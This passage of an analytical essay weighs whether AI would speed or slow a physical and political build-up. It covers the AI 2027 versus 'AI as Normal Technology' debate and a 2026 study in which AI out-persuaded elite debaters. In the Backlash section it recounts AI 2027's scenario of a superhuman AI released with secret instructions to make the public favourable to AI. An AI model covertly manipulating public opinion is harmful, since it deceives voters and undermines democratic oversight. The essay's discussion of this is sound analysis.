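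This answer works well for software, which a doctor can start using during a lunch break, but a company can't open a copper smelter without being noticed. The team concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, but thinks they can be overcome. A contributor to Asterisk's discussion of when AI could do without humans expects that stage to be slow even once the technology works. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable robot prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, and mentions regulatory approval as one of the things that take time.

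The two groups have argued directly several times, including on the Limitless Podcast, where Narayanan debated Daniel Kokotajlo. They also wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well, but faster and cheaper. Both groups expect AI to behave like an ordinary technology until strong AGI arrives, which they think will probably not happen before 2029. They agree that if someone developed and deployed it within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

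Kokotajlo and his colleagues still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI can reach strong AGI by improving itself. Kokotajlo's group expects automated research to speed up progress dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI requires real-world feedback, which limits the pace no matter how good the technical design is. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

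Narayanan and Kapoor mostly deny that superintelligent AI will soon exist, so citing them as evidence that politics would restrain it stretches their argument. Neither the joint essay nor their case for slow adoption settles what a frightened government would do if it had AI that could run every factory in the country.

### Would AI speed up politics or slow it down?

AI lawyers and advisers could shorten political delays by doing the paperwork, as Shulman expects, but much of the delay comes from public comment periods, hearings and waiting for a judge. If a permit takes one year of preparation and one year of waiting, AI that did all the preparation instantly would still leave the year of waiting. Opponents would have AI lawyers too, and could file many more objections at very little cost.

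Many officials and lawyers already use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week, and another in which the share of legal professionals using it rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures do not show whether any case or permit was finished sooner. AI advice also helps an official who already wants to approve a project more than one who fears losing an election over a new power line.

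#### Can AI win the argument?

Persuasion by AI might change what officials and voters want, and there is now good experimental evidence on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

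The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

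AI also got people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. An AI campaign might therefore help to win a single vote on a special economic zone, but it would have to keep persuading people to protect a build-up that took years. It might be able to, since AI conversations are cheap, but the study did not test repeated campaigns.

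The study also did not test the kind of dispute that stops a factory. The participants had agreed to take part, they heard from only one side, and they did not face a data centre being built beside their homes. In a real campaign, many opponents would refuse to talk to a developer's chatbot, and others would ask their own AI for counterarguments. AI's advantage over human debaters matters much less when both sides have the same AI. A company or government with far better AI than its opponents would be in a stronger position, and a fast software takeoff could create that gap.

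AI 2027 argues that its scenario would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already fear China and want to believe that their AI is safe. This is plausible for a small number of officials who talk to the same AI every day, but less convincing for town councils, judges and millions of voters.

#### Backlash

The same abilities could make political delays longer. People who lose their jobs to AI, or find that a chatbot has been trying to change their vote, may demand a halt. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the government releases a superhuman AI with secret instructions to make the public more favourable to AI. If those instructions leaked, opponents would have a strong argument for a moratorium. Texas halted new data-centre connections in 2026 over much more ordinary worries about electricity, water and bills.

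Public backlash would probably slow factories more than software. A software takeoff could be over before most people knew it had begun, so they would direct their anger mainly at the machines built afterwards.

AI seems likely to save time where a government already wants a build-up and only needs the legal work done. It is much less likely to save time where voters or officials oppose one, and it may add years in those places. The outcome in a democracy might depend on whether the first large zone opens before or after AI has taken many people's jobs.
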